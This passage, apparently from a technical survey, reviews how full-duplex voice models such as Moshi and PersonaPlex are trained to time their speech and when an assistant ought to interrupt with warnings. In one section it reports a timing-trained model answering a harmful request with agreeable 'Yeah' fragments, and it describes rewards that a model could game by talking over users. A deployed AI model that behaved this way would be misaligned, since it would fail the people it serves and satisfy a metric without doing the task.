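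Training on more recordings doesn't necessarily improve a model's timing. Adding telephone calls to Diffuplex's training data made it quicker but worse at waiting. The callers are also just chatting, which is poor training for an assistant. Conversations between users and assistants have more useful content, but *Decoupling Turn-Taking from Semantics* reports that neither kind of data was enough on its own to teach a model both what to say and how to take turns.

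### Preference pairs from real conversations

For *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) at Kyutai built more than 150,000 preference pairs from open-ended conversations between Moshi and its users. Each pair consists of two responses to the same context, with one marked as better.

A language model, Mistral Large 2, chose between the responses, rather than the users. It read transcripts of the conversations and scored Moshi's replies for helpfulness, safety, accuracy, tone and how well they followed instructions, and for whether Moshi talked over the user or failed to answer. If the content of a reply was bad, the language model wrote a better one. If Moshi had interrupted, the better response started after the user had finished, often with the same words. If Moshi had stayed silent for too long, the better response was an answer at the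 right time. Language models are unreliable with timestamps, so the researchers also wrote a program to detect timing problems. For privacy, they discarded the users' voices and used synthetic speech with the same timing.

They trained Moshi on these pairs with a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let x be the conversation so far, w the better response and l the worse one. Let π be the probability that the model gives to a response now, and π₀ the probability that it gave before this training began. For each pair, DPO tries to minimise

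L = −log σ(β log[π(w|x)/π₀(w|x)] − β log[π(l|x)/π₀(l|x)]).

This trains the model to raise the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, compared with where it started. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model moves from its original behaviour.

For example, suppose w is waiting for the user to finish and l is cutting in. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of waiting and halves that of cutting in, the loss falls to 0.51 with β = 0.3, the value Wu and colleagues chose. They also divided each term by the length of the response, which this example leaves out.

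The calculation uses only the probabilities of Moshi's text stream. This stream contains blanks called padding tokens when Moshi has no new word to say, so it determines when Moshi speaks as well as what it says. Including the audio probabilities made training unstable and the model's answers worse.

### The effect of penalising silence

Of the 154,301 pairs with distinct contexts, 57 per cent concerned timing only, 20 per cent content only and 23 per cent both. In 82 per cent of the timing-only pairs, Moshi had failed to answer in time. In the other 18 per cent, it had cut the user off, so the timing-only pairs mostly trained it to speak up rather than wait.

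Wu and colleagues trained Moshi on different selections of pairs to see what effect each kind had. They measured output length as the number of words Moshi produced before reaching 20 padding tokens, and tested its knowledge with three sets of spoken questions.

| Pairs used for training | Number of pairs | Output length | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.8 words | 36.1% |
| Content only | 30,045 | 26.5 words | 36.7% |
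| Interruptions only | 16,177 | 26.1 words | 37.2% |
| Silences only | 72,223 | 88.5 words | 39.4% |
| Interruptions and silences | 88,400 | 87.0 words | 39.6% |
| All | 154,301 | 81.2 words | 39.8% |
| Rebalanced mix | 93,490 | 51.4 words | 39.2% |

Training on the silence pairs alone more than quadrupled the output length. In each pair, the better response contains speech where the worse one has silence. The model probably learned to make silence less likely everywhere, including where it should stop, because doing so satisfies most of the pairs. There were also far more silence pairs than interruption pairs, which may explain some of the difference between their effects.

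Wu and colleagues say that adding the interruption pairs moderated the "runaway" speech, but it shortened the output by only 1.5 words. Removing silence pairs shortened it much more. Judging by the percentages they report, the rebalanced mix kept nearly all the interruption pairs but only about one in eight of the silence pairs. This mix cut the output to 51.4 words and preserved most of the improvement in answers.

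That is still two and a half times the original length, and the balance didn't carry over to another voice. When the team trained a version of Moshi with a slightly different voice on the same mix, its output length rose from 19.3 to 91.3 words. Before letting people talk to the retrained models, the team also tuned their silence with a setting called a padding multiplier, choosing its value by trying the models out.

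People then talked to the original and retrained versions of Moshi for four hours each, and other people rated the conversations. In conversations of about 30 seconds, the retrained version did better on coherence, engagement and helpfulness. At about 90 and 120 seconds, it was still more engaging, but results for coherence and helpfulness were mixed. Most of the pairs corrected the first bad reply in a conversation, which may be why the improvement was clearest near the start.

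These ratings are weak evidence of how the timing felt. The raters read transcripts instead of hearing the conversations, and the people who had talked to Moshi didn't rate it. The raters also had instructions to give the highest marks for engagement to a chatbot that encouraged the user to continue, which favours talkative chatbots.

In one transcript, the retrained Moshi still interrupts the user. A user who is nervous about a first trip abroad asks, "Can you help me?" About half a second before the question ends, Moshi starts asking about plans for Australia, and the user has to ask for help again.

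### Rewards for four behaviours

Reinforcement learning lets the model learn from its own responses. In their June 2026 study, Ohashi and colleagues used it to train Moshi and PersonaPlex on four behaviours: waiting through pauses, replying at turn ends, giving backchannels and responding to interruptions. They extracted short examples of each from recorded conversations. For one of the resulting models, Kyutai's *moshika-rl-seamless*, they used up to 2,000 examples per behaviour from Seamless Interaction, a 4,000-hour collection, according to the model's page. They trained other versions on the Fisher telephone calls.

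The model receives one side of an example and produces several responses, and a program scores each one. Each behaviour has its own reward, and replies at turn ends and after interruptions also receive a reward for content. The last column of the table follows from these rewards.

| Reward | What earns it | What would score best if it were the only reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Making no more than a very short sound during the user's turn | Never speaking |
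| Turn ends | Starting soon after the user finishes | Speaking at every opportunity |
| Backchannels | Short sounds near the points where the person in the recording made them | Saying "mhmm" and never taking a turn |
| User interruptions | Replying soon after the interruption ends | Replying at once, even with nonsense |
| Content | A relevant and natural reply, according to a language model | A good answer, however late |

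The reward for handling user interruptions measures how soon the model replies afterwards, not how soon it stops talking. A model could therefore score well while talking over much of what the user says.

The training method, group relative policy optimisation, compares each response with the others to the same example. If r(i) is the reward for response i, its advantage is

A(i) = (r(i) − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

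The model then becomes more likely to produce responses with a positive advantage and less likely to produce those with a negative one. Suppose it generates four responses to the same pause, three silent and one spoken. With rewards of 1 for silence and 0 for speech, each silent response has an advantage of 0.58 and the spoken one −1.73, so the rare mistake has the largest effect. If all four responses are silent, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that example. A separate penalty discourages the model from moving too far from its original behaviour.

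The reward for content is there because training on timing can damage what a model says. *ASPIRin* (Hsiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning on timing made models repeat themselves and eventually collapse. To prevent this, they reduced the model's choice during training to speech or silence, ignoring the particular words. The content score for its replies still fell from 3.89 to 3.73. Ohashi and colleagues instead had a large language model read a transcript of each reply and score its relevance and naturalness. They standardised this score separately from the reward for speed and gave the two equal weight.

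### Results of the four rewards

Moshi improved on all four behaviours, whichever recordings it learned from.

| Full-Duplex-Bench result for Moshi | Before | After training on Fisher | After training on Seamless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers in artificial pauses (lower is better) | 44.5% | 22.6% | 30.7% |
| Takeovers in recorded pauses (lower is better) | 52.8% | 41.7% | 46.3% |
| Takeovers at turn ends (higher is better) | 73.9% | 96.6% | 95.8% |
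| Average delay after a turn end | 0.16 s | 0.12 s | 0.16 s |
| Takeovers in the backchannel test (lower is better) | 25.5% | 9.1% | 14.5% |
| Average delay after a user's interruption | 1.38 s | 0.46 s | 0.41 s |

Moshi took over less often in pauses and more often at turn ends, so it had become better at telling the two apart, not simply quieter or more eager. It still took over in more than four in ten recorded pauses, which would be hard to put up with in a real conversation.

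Ohashi and colleagues also trained versions that each lacked one reward. Without the reward for pauses, takeovers in recorded pauses rose from 42 to 74 per cent, well above the rate before training, and the average delay after a turn end fell to 0.05 seconds. Without the reward for turn ends, takeovers in pauses fell to 29 per cent, but the delay rose to 0.30 seconds. Removing the reward for content lowered the score for replies to interruptions from 3.58 to 3.05 out of 5. These results fit the table of what each reward would favour alone, although no version was trained with only one reward.

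The rewards resemble the benchmark's measures, so some improvement on it was to be expected. More convincingly, the retrained models took turns more smoothly in live conversations with OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, on tasks such as ordering, scheduling and correcting earlier information. A language model scored those conversations, and no people had yet tried the models as part of the study.

*HiPLEX* (October 2026) trains on 73,561 examples of the same four behaviours. It reports that unmodified Moshi took over at only 39 per cent of turn ends, compared with 74 per cent here. Because the same model scored so differently in the two papers, gains within one paper are more reliable than comparisons between papers.

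Reinforcement learning has improved other models too. In *SteerDuplex* (2026), it reduced interruptions during artificial pauses from 26.5 to 9 per cent and raised the share of correct responses after a user's interruption from 72.5 to 82.5 per cent. The model's rate of recovery after background speech hardly changed, going from 60 to 59 per cent.

The choice of recordings affected more than timing. After training on Fisher, PersonaPlex's score on tasks where it should refuse or redirect a harmful request fell from 3.26 to 3.00. Training on Seamless didn't lower the score. In one example conversation, the original model had already failed to refuse a harmful request, and the Fisher-trained model responded to it with "Yeah" and other cooperative fragments. Ohashi and colleagues think it had picked up the agreeable style of people chatting on the telephone. The backchannel reward doesn't depend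 on what the user has just proposed, so a well-timed "yeah" can earn it even after a harmful request.

### Separating when to speak from what to say

In *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose DuplexPO, a method meant to change a model's timing without changing its knowledge. They argue that imitating whole conversations teaches an assistant to chat like the people in them, when it only needs to learn their timing. DuplexPO therefore trains only on short windows around the moments when someone starts speaking, gives a backchannel or stops for an interruption. The model follows the recorded conversation until a window starts, then makes its own decisions within the window and gets a reward.

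Its reward for starting differs from the one for turn ends in the Kyutai study, where a faster reply scores higher. In DuplexPO, the highest score goes to a model that starts exactly when the person in the recording did. If the model starts τ seconds away from that moment, the reward is

R = exp(−τ² / 2s²),

where s sets how much error the reward tolerates and can differ for early and late starts. If s were half a second, a start half a second off would earn 0.61 and one a full second off 0.14. Other parts of the reward favour well-placed backchannels and penalise talking on after an interruption.

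The most useful comparison is with a model trained by imitation on the same conversations. The second and third columns of results come from Full-Duplex-Bench v3, which uses hesitant, broken speech.

| Model | Average error in start time on Fisher | Delay on hesitant speech | Starts over the user's voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the conversations | 0.98 s | 7.33 s | 8% |
| After imitating them | 1.14 s | 14.24 s | 4% |
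| After DuplexPO | 0.69 s | 0.24 s | 5% |

Imitation made the model's timing on Fisher less accurate. The imitation-trained model interrupted hesitant speakers less often, but only because it waited more than 14 seconds to reply, by which time most people would have given up. The DuplexPO model interrupted about as rarely and replied almost at once. It also did slightly better than the original model on all eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. Imitation's poor results were therefore due at least partly to the method rather than the conversations.

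However, the low interruption rate doesn't count times when the assistant starts speaking during the user's own pauses, so an assistant that answered while the cleaner was looking along the shelf wouldn't raise it. A separate measure partly covers this case. DuplexPO always stopped speaking before the user resumed, but the cleaner might still lose her train of thought. The average error of 0.69 seconds on Fisher is also more than three times the usual gap between people's turns.

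A Gemini model rated DuplexPO's conversations better than the original's in 77 per cent of cases on Fisher and, leaving out ties, 69 per cent on Seamless. Li and colleagues treat this as evidence of a better user experience, but Gemini worked from transcripts, timestamps and statistics. They accept that a person's timing in a recording is only one of several reasonable choices, and that preferences vary with the speaker, language and setting.

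They also tried DPO on the best- and worst-scoring responses in each window, but it did worse than the group method on most measures, especially on giving up the floor. The group method may work better because it learns from all the responses, not just the two extremes.

### Training a model to judge timing

A fixed formula can measure a delay but not whether an interruption was justified. *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to judge this from recordings of both speakers. The model writes one analysis of what the assistant said and another of when it said it, then gives a single score of 1 if both content and timing are acceptable and 0 otherwise.

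The list of timing errors includes interrupting during a pause, stopping for a backchannel, replying too late and ignoring a user's interruption. It excludes supportive or justified overlap, so in principle the model could rate an interruption to warn about bleach as acceptable. In practice, that would depend on whether its training examples included such warnings. Those examples were 6,361 synthetic dialogues, 100 recordings of people talking to each other and 289 recordings of people talking to machines.

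The model matched the correct label on 98.5 per cent of synthetic dialogues similar to its training data. On 44 real conversations between people and machines, it scored 77.3 per cent and GPT-4o scored 68.2 per cent, a difference of only four conversations. Without real recordings in its training, the model scored 56.8 per cent, little better than chance. On 53 conversations between people, GPT-4o matched more of the labels than the model did, although it tended to miss errors and rate bad exchanges as good.

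The single score could be a problem in reinforcement learning. A response gets 0 if its content is bad, its timing is bad, or both, so an excellent answer in the middle of the user's sentence scores the same as well-timed nonsense. If every response in a group gets 0, the assistant can't learn which was least bad. The researchers suggest scoring content and timing separately. Their model is a promising way to judge timing, but they haven't yet used it to train a voice assistant.

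### Calibrating artificial conversations to people's judgements

People may want different timing from a tutor than from a negotiator, but few recordings show an assistant in either role. Developers can have a language model write such conversations, but the timing will then reflect the model's judgement, which may differ from people's. *DUPLEXGEN* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) corrects the timing using a small number of human judgements.

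In one study, researchers recruited 248 people in the United States and Britain and showed them what a user was saying, a few words at a time. At each point where a listener might plausibly respond, five of them chose whether the AI should listen, give a backchannel or take the floor. The annotators couldn't see what came next, so they faced much the same uncertainty as an assistant.

The researchers trained a language model to predict the share of people who chose each action. If three people chose to listen, one chose a backchannel and one chose to take the floor, the targets were 60, 20 and 20 per cent. A majority vote would have made listening the only target and hidden the disagreement.

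The judgements covered three tasks the researchers call cooperative (tutoring, planning and interviewing) and three they call competitive (negotiation, persuasion and social chat). People wanted the AI to take the floor about 6 percentage points more often in the competitive tasks and to give backchannels about 5 points less often. These differences are statistically clear but not large, so what makes timing acceptable may be mostly the same in all six tasks.

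The language model learned more about these preferences from judgements on 120 dialogues than from 2,400 conversations in Switchboard, an older collection of telephone calls. For the middle of three model sizes, the average mismatch with people's choices (zero is a perfect match) was 0.62 after training on the judgements and 0.75 after training on Switchboard. Training on Switchboard first and then on the judgements usually worked best.

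The Switchboard model predicted too much silence and too few backchannels, possibly because people want more acknowledgement from an assistant than strangers give each other on the telephone. If so, copying human timing would not fully satisfy users' preferences. But the annotators were reading rather than listening, which may have made silence seem emptier to them.

Kim and colleagues then generated 1,623 hours of conversation and used them to train PersonaPlex. Listeners rated the naturalness of its turn-taking at 3.69 out of 5, up from 3.56 for the original model. Ratings for tutoring improved from 3.37 to 3.75, but ratings for interviewing didn't improve. The team trained a separate version of the model for each task, so the results don't show that one assistant could recognise a change of situation and adjust its timing. The judgements used in training also didn't account for intonation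 or the length of pauses.

### Which standard each method teaches

These methods mostly teach what people do and what the user prefers, which are two of the four standards for good timing. The preferences used in training usually come from someone other than the user.

| Training signal | Standard it encodes |
|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded calls | What people do |
| Kyutai's preference pairs | What the user prefers, as a language model and a timing program estimate it |
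| Four rewards | What people do in pauses and backchannels, plus the developers' preference for fast replies |
| Content judge added to the four rewards | What the user prefers to hear, as a language model estimates it; nothing about timing |
| DuplexPO | What people do, at selected moments |
| Dual-axis reward model | What people normally do, as annotators and synthetic examples define it |
| DuplexGen | What people prefer in a given situation, as readers judge it |

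None of these signals teaches a model to follow a user's request, such as to stay quiet for a while. The model needs training on instructions about timing to do that. In *F-Actor*, Züfle, Klejch and colleagues (2026) trained a small full-duplex model of the same name to follow instructions about backchannels, interruptions and who should start the conversation. Either a developer or a user could write such instructions, so the ability to follow them doesn't determine whose instructions take priority.

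None of the timing rewards measure what serves the user, either. TACT and the reward for pauses both favour a model that stays silent while the cleaner describes her plan to mix bleach and vinegar. Enough such examples would teach the model to keep quiet, which fits the finding in the title of *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (2026). To reward a warning, a developer would first have to decide which dangers justify an interruption and label examples of them.

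## When an assistant should interrupt

An assistant has a strong case for interrupting when four things are true:

1. It has good reason to think that the user is about to come to harm.
2. Speaking now would probably prevent the harm.
3. Waiting would not.
4. The user would accept the intrusion on reflection.

The cleaner's plan to mix bleach with vinegar meets all four conditions. She has named both chemicals, a few words would probably stop her, the gas could reach her soon after she mixes them, and she doesn't want to breathe it. Most mistakes people make aloud fail at least one condition. *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* found that current full-duplex models speak far less reliably when they hear about a hazard than when someone addresses them, so this standard is still a goal for them.

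### How sure the assistant has to be

The assistant may be wrong about the danger. It may have misheard "bleach", or the user may be describing something foolish her sister did. But if the assistant waited until it was certain, it would hardly ever warn anyone. How sure it needs to be depends on what is at stake.

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), worked out a rule for this kind of decision. His example, a Microsoft program called LookOut, read the email on a user's screen, estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting, and decided whether to open her calendar. The same reasoning applies to the probability that a user is in danger.

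Let p be the probability that the danger is real. Let B be how much better it is to speak than to stay silent if the danger is real, and C how much worse it is to speak if it isn't. Speaking has the higher expected value when pB > (1 − p)C, which is the same as

p > C/(B + C).

If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a true warning brings 50 units of benefit, the assistant should speak when the probability of danger exceeds 2 per cent. If a true warning brings only 0.5 units of benefit, the threshold is 67 per cent. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold should be higher then.

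LookOut could also ask the user what she wanted. A question is usually less useful than the right action and less annoying than the wrong one, so it works best at intermediate probabilities of danger. Suppose "Did you say vinegar?" is worth only 40 if the danger is real, because it delays the warning, and −0.5 if it isn't. With the other figures as before, the assistant should stay silent below 1.2 per cent, ask between 1.2 and 4.8 per cent, and warn above that. A spoken question still interrupts the user, so it is more disruptive than a question on a screen would be.

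The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p. In *PRISM*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested a modern version on agents that watch people code, write and go about daily life, and offer help by text. When the model was poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities didn't match how often people needed help, a plain threshold of 50 per cent worked best. It scored 81 out of 100 on a measure that combines finding the right moments with avoiding the wrong ones. A threshold based on both the estimated need and the harm from missed or unneeded help scored 70, and one based on the harm alone scored 47. A developer who puts a model's raw confidence into the formula could therefore do worse than one who ignores that harm.

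### Twenty false alarms a day

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when real dangers are rare. Suppose a user says 1,000 things in a day and one of them reveals a hazard. Suppose also that the detector catches 95 per cent of hazards and wrongly reacts to 2 per cent of harmless remarks. It will give about 20 false warnings a day for roughly one true one, so each warning has a 4.5 per cent chance of being right.

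Hardly anyone would put up with this assistant, yet the rule allows its interruptions because 4.5 per cent is above the 2 per cent threshold. Over a day, the benefit of the true warnings is 47.5 (0.95 × 50) and the harm from the false ones is 20. The calculation assumes that the twentieth false alarm does no more harm than the first, and that the user still pays attention to the next warning.

Most people also encounter far fewer than one hazard a day. The table shows what happens when hazards are rarer or the detector makes fewer mistakes, with detection still at 95 per cent.

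| Remarks that reveal a hazard | Harmless remarks that trigger a warning | False warnings per true one | Chance that a warning is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 21 | 4.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 2,105 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 105 | 0.9% |

In the last two rows, the assistant should stay silent even though the benefit of a true warning is 50 times the harm of a false one.

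A false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent is realistic in a narrow setting. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) presents a speech agent that joins meetings and corrects mistakes about a document it has read. In 180 simulated conversations of 60 turns each, none containing errors or unanswered questions, the agent spoke 51 times, or in about 0.5 per cent of turns. But it can check every claim against the document, whereas an assistant in a bathroom has to judge from what it hears.

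Developers could also limit the number of interruptions directly. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gave AI agents a fixed number of requests to the user per session. In tests with three GPT models, these agents earned 3 to 4 points more reward than agents that used only a threshold, while taking up the same amount of user attention. A fixed limit makes an agent save its requests for when they matter most. It would work badly for safety warnings, however, because the assistant might use its last interruption on the tiles and then be unable to warn the user about the bleach.

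### Whether the user will still listen

A warning prevents harm only if the user acts on it, and a user who has heard nineteen false warnings that day may ignore the next one. This habituation can cancel the whole benefit of the warnings. In the 20-a-day example, the assistant does more good than harm only if the user heeds at least 42 per cent of its true warnings (20 divided by 47.5), and she has little reason to heed any warning when more than nine in ten are false.

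Habituation is a good argument against frequent or vague warnings, but a much weaker argument against rare, specific ones. Dong and colleagues count a safety interruption as successful only if the model names the particular risk and explains why it is dangerous or what to do instead. "Stop, bleach and vinegar make chlorine gas" would meet that standard, unlike "Be careful!" A specific warning also does less harm when it is wrong, because the user can see the mistake at once ("No, that bottle's just water") and carry on.

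Even so, a false alarm does more harm than wasting the seconds it takes to hear. *Opportune moments for task interruptions* (Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that people are slower and make more mistakes when they return to an interrupted task. In particular, they lose their place and repeat a step they have finished or skip one they haven't. Longer interruptions do more harm, and interruptions between steps do less than those in the middle of one. *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* reports that people sometimes forget to go back to the task at all.

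Hirsch and colleagues also tested much shorter interruptions than some earlier studies had used. They had 48 students work through sequences of six quick sorting tasks and sometimes interrupted them for two or four seconds, about as long as a spoken warning. The students recovered worst from interruptions before the third task. They did better when the interruption came before the fourth, which began a new group of three tasks.

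Interruptions can also affect the rest of the day's work. In *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance*, people who were interrupted more often got better at the interrupted tasks but slower at the uninterrupted ones, perhaps because they were expecting the next interruption.

People in these experiments had to stop and do a second task, whereas a user only has to listen to a warning, so a warning is probably less disruptive. But losing one's place can be dangerous in itself. If an assistant interrupts about something harmless while someone is counting out tablets, that person might take a dose twice.

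### Leaving people room to correct themselves

One objection to the claim that waiting is not good enough appeals to autonomy. People are entitled to find and fix their own mistakes, and an assistant that interrupts takes away that chance. Ordinary conversation gives this objection some support.

The sociologists Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, who published an account of turn-taking in 1974, also studied repair, their term for how people deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977) found that speakers fix most slips themselves, usually within the same turn. Listeners rarely interrupt to correct a slip. They wait until the turn could be complete, and often slightly longer, which gives the speaker another chance to fix it.

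In one recording, a boy counting aloud in a game of tag says "six, eleven eight nine ten". A girl waits until he reaches ten, then asks, "Eleven? eight, nine, ten?" She points out the mistake but leaves him to correct it, which he does only after another child asks too. When listeners do supply the correction, they often soften it with "I think" or phrase it as a question. Schegloff and colleagues call this pattern a preference for self-correction. By "preference" they mean how conversation is organised, regardless of what the speakers want.

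Kendrick (2015), in *The intersection of turn-taking and repair*, timed responses in about nine hours of filmed English conversation. Listeners who started a repair most often did so about 700 ms after the turn ended, compared with 300 ms for answers to yes-or-no questions. Kendrick doubts that they were always waiting for the speaker's sake, since some were still working out what they had heard. Outright corrections came sooner, after a median of 274 ms, although he timed only 12. People seem to correct each other without much hesitation, but they did so only about once every 40 minutes in these recordings.

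Oh and colleagues built the preference for self-correction into Jarvis. The agent waits until it has detected the same problem twice and checks whether anyone has fixed it in the meantime. In simulated conversations where the speakers corrected their own errors, it stayed silent after 97 per cent of the corrections. Without this mechanism, it spoke before the speaker's correction 80 per cent of the time.

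Holding back also made Jarvis miss errors that nobody else caught. It let 166 of 720 such errors pass. In 44 of those cases, it had detected a problem and waited for it to come up again, but never returned to it. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProACT*, also want an agent to keep quiet while a group sorts out its own problem, but they count a "risky commitment" as a reason to speak. This is when a group moves towards a decision before dealing with important risks.

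The preference for self-correction works well for slips. Someone who says "bleach" when she means "baking soda" will probably hear the mistake herself. But the cleaner meant what she said and doesn't know it's dangerous, so waiting won't help her notice. Waiting respects people's autonomy only if they know enough to correct themselves. An assistant should therefore interrupt when the speaker is unlikely to catch a dangerous mistake before it does irreversible harm. The warning supports her autonomy by giving her the fact she needs to decide for herself.

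### Cutting in or waiting for the end of the sentence

Even when an assistant should speak, it can often wait a second or two. If it is quick enough, it can warn the cleaner right after she says "vinegar" without interrupting her. If it needs another second, she will already be talking about shutting the door, and it must either talk over her or wait for the next completion point.

Horvitz's reasoning extends to this choice. Let q be the chance that a real danger does its harm during the wait, and K the extra cost of cutting in mid-sentence. Let r be the share of false alarms that the rest of the sentence would clear up, as when she ends with "which is what my sister did, the idiot". If a warning would be worth giving at either moment, cutting in is better when

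pqB > K + (1 − p)rC.

The left side is the harm that waiting risks, and the right side is the trouble it saves. With p = 0.5, B = 50, C = 1, K = 1 and r = 0.4, the assistant should interrupt if q is above about 5 per cent. It can let her finish if the bottles are still on the shelf, but it should interrupt if she says "I'm pouring it in now" or the microphone picks up the sound of pouring.

Researchers studying computer notifications reached a similar compromise, called bounded deferral. The system holds an alert until the user is free or a fixed maximum delay has passed. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (2005), found that busy spells among 113 office workers lasted 43 seconds on average, so most alerts wouldn't have to wait long. Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, treat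 the length of the delay as a decision problem. In speech, completion points usually come every few seconds, so the maximum could be a second or two for a warning about poison gas and much longer for something less urgent.

*Time and Space* (2026) proposes that an agent should speak only when a deadline is near, the matter is still unresolved, and the benefit of speaking outweighs the disruption. Waiting until then gives people the most time to sort things out themselves. The rule works better for a reminder to renew a passport, which has a known deadline, than for a warning about a hazard in the bathroom, where the assistant can only guess when the harm will come.

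People seem to make the same trade-off when they interrupt each other. In *Eliciting Spoken Interruptions to Inform Proactive Speech Agent Design*, Edwards, Janssen and colleagues (2021) asked 52 people to put questions to a Tetris player they believed was playing live. Many waited for an easy moment in the game, but participants spoke sooner when the screen marked the question as urgent. Some changed their wording or tone to show the urgency. Few used openers such as "sorry" or "excuse me". Marking a question as urgent meant only that the player's rating of the interruption counted ten times as much towards a bonus. That rating rewarded good timing rather than speed, so the word "urgent" alone may have hurried people.

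An assistant could also ask for permission first. In one mode, Jarvis raises a virtual hand in the video meeting and waits for someone to call on it. Of 23 people who tried it in live meetings, 10 preferred the raised hand, 5 preferred that it just speak, and 8 said it depends. The median wait for permission was 6.5 seconds, but one in ten waits lasted more than 50 seconds. Asking first is considerate when the assistant wants to correct a sample size, but it is far too slow for a warning about chlorine.

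### Whether the user would accept it

The claim that the user would, on reflection, accept the intrusion is the easiest of the four to abuse. The objection from paternalism is that a company could persuade itself that users would be grateful for remarks about their drinking, posture or partners, and nobody can check what users would think after calm reflection.

The best reply is to limit the claim to cases where the user lacks a fact, excluding those where she has different values. The cleaner wants a clean bathroom and healthy lungs, and a warning helps her with both. A climber who says he is going up without a rope already knows the risk, so telling him about it would only express disapproval. A warning also leaves the decision with the user, though repeating it after she has understood it is nagging.

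*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) builds similar limits into its formula for when an agent should act. The formula counts long-term benefits only if the user endorses them. It also requires authorisation, however large the benefit, which raises the question of whether an assistant should interrupt a user who has forbidden interruptions but is now in danger.

PRISM uses the user's likely reaction as its test. An agent speaks only if the probability that she will accept its help is at least

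C/(C + nB),

where n is the probability that she needs help and B is here the cost of failing to help when she does. With C = 1 and B = 50, an agent that is certain of the need can speak even if there is only a 2 per cent chance that she will accept. If it puts the need at 2 per cent, it requires a 50 per cent chance. This is a sensible brake on unwanted help, but accepting help at the time isn't the same as being glad of it later. Developers could ask users a day later which interruptions they were glad of, although this would reveal nothing about the warnings that the assistant failed to give.

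### Four harder cases

The bleach example is easy because the harm is serious, imminent and unknown to the speaker. Each of the four cases below lacks at least one of these features. The values of B are rough guesses, with the harm of a false alarm again set at 1.

| What the user says | B | Threshold | When to speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| "One methotrexate in each day of the pill box" | 50 | 2% | As soon as he finishes the sentence |
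| "A half plus a third, so add the tops and add the bottoms" | 0.5 | 67% | After she has had time to notice |
| "We went to Lisbon in 2015, the summer of the Brexit vote" | Below 0 | None | Not at all, unless the date matters |
| "If I'd made him see a doctor, he'd still be alive" | Below 0 | None | When she has finished |

Suppose a man filling a pill box mentions that he takes methotrexate every day. Doctors prescribe methotrexate for arthritis once a week, and taking it daily can kill. The assistant should say something, but it can let him finish his sentence first because he is only filling the box. If he had the second day's tablet in his hand, it should interrupt. It may also have misheard "metformin", a diabetes drug that people do take daily, so it should check by asking "Did you say methotrexate?" A gentle hint of the kind listeners usually give each other, such as "Every day?",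 would be a mistake here because it invites him to say "yes" and carry on. The assistant should tell him that the usual dose for arthritis is weekly and that daily doses are dangerous, and it shouldn't drop the subject until he has understood.

The student's method gives two fifths, which is less than the half she started with, so the assistant can be practically certain that she is wrong, far above the 67 per cent threshold. It should still wait, because waiting does no lasting harm and she may spot the problem when she sees the answer. Schegloff and colleagues mention an apparent exception to the preference for self-correction. Adults seem to correct children more freely, and the same may hold for anyone who is "not-yet-competent" at something. A student can therefore expect more correction from a tutor than from a friend. But Schegloff and colleagues describe such correction as temporary,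 until the learner can correct herself, and she won't get any practice at that if the tutor always speaks first. A good moment to interrupt would be when she uses the same method on the next problem.

The Brexit vote was in 2016, so one of the storyteller's details is wrong. B is the value of a true correction minus the disruption it causes. For a holiday anecdote B is negative, so the assistant should not speak, however certain it is. It would be a mistake to treat B as small but positive. If B were 0.01, the threshold would be 99 per cent, and an assistant surer than that would interrupt the story to correct the year. If she were dictating the same sentence for a visa application, the date would matter, and the assistant should raise it when she had finished.

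The grieving woman may well be blaming herself unfairly, although the assistant can't know whether an earlier visit to the doctor would have saved him. Even if it could, interrupting to say it wasn't her fault would treat her grief as a factual error. She may need to say aloud that she blames herself before she can listen to anyone disagree, and waiting a few more seconds won't harm her. Afterwards, she might want comfort more than correction. If she then said she wanted to die, the assistant would have to respond, but it should still let her finish, because interrupting could stop her from saying more.

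## Whether voice models speak up about errors and dangers

If an assistant says nothing about the bleach, it may have missed the danger, or noticed it and kept quiet. The cleaner can't tell which. An assistant can also speak without helping, for example by replying that vinegar is great on limescale. An assistant that misses dangers needs more knowledge or more time to think. One that notices them but stays quiet needs different training, or a design that lets it interrupt. Changing when an assistant speaks won't help if its replies are useless.

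### Changing one sentence

In *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (September 2026), Peng, Nuchged and colleagues tested what makes a full-duplex model start talking. They wrote 40 English monologues on everyday topics, each about 50 seconds long, and made ten versions of each that differ at a single point. At that point, the speaker might ask the assistant a question, repeat a false claim that she attributes to an authority, or mention something dangerous she is about to do. In the neutral version, she says nothing that calls for a response. The words before and after are identical, so a consistent difference in the model's behaviour must come from the change.

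Synthetic voices read the monologues, and the researchers cut every gap between words to 0.12 seconds or less. In the uncut recordings, sentences typically ended with a pause of about 0.88 seconds. A model that reacts to pauses might have started talking during one and appeared to be reacting to the false claim.

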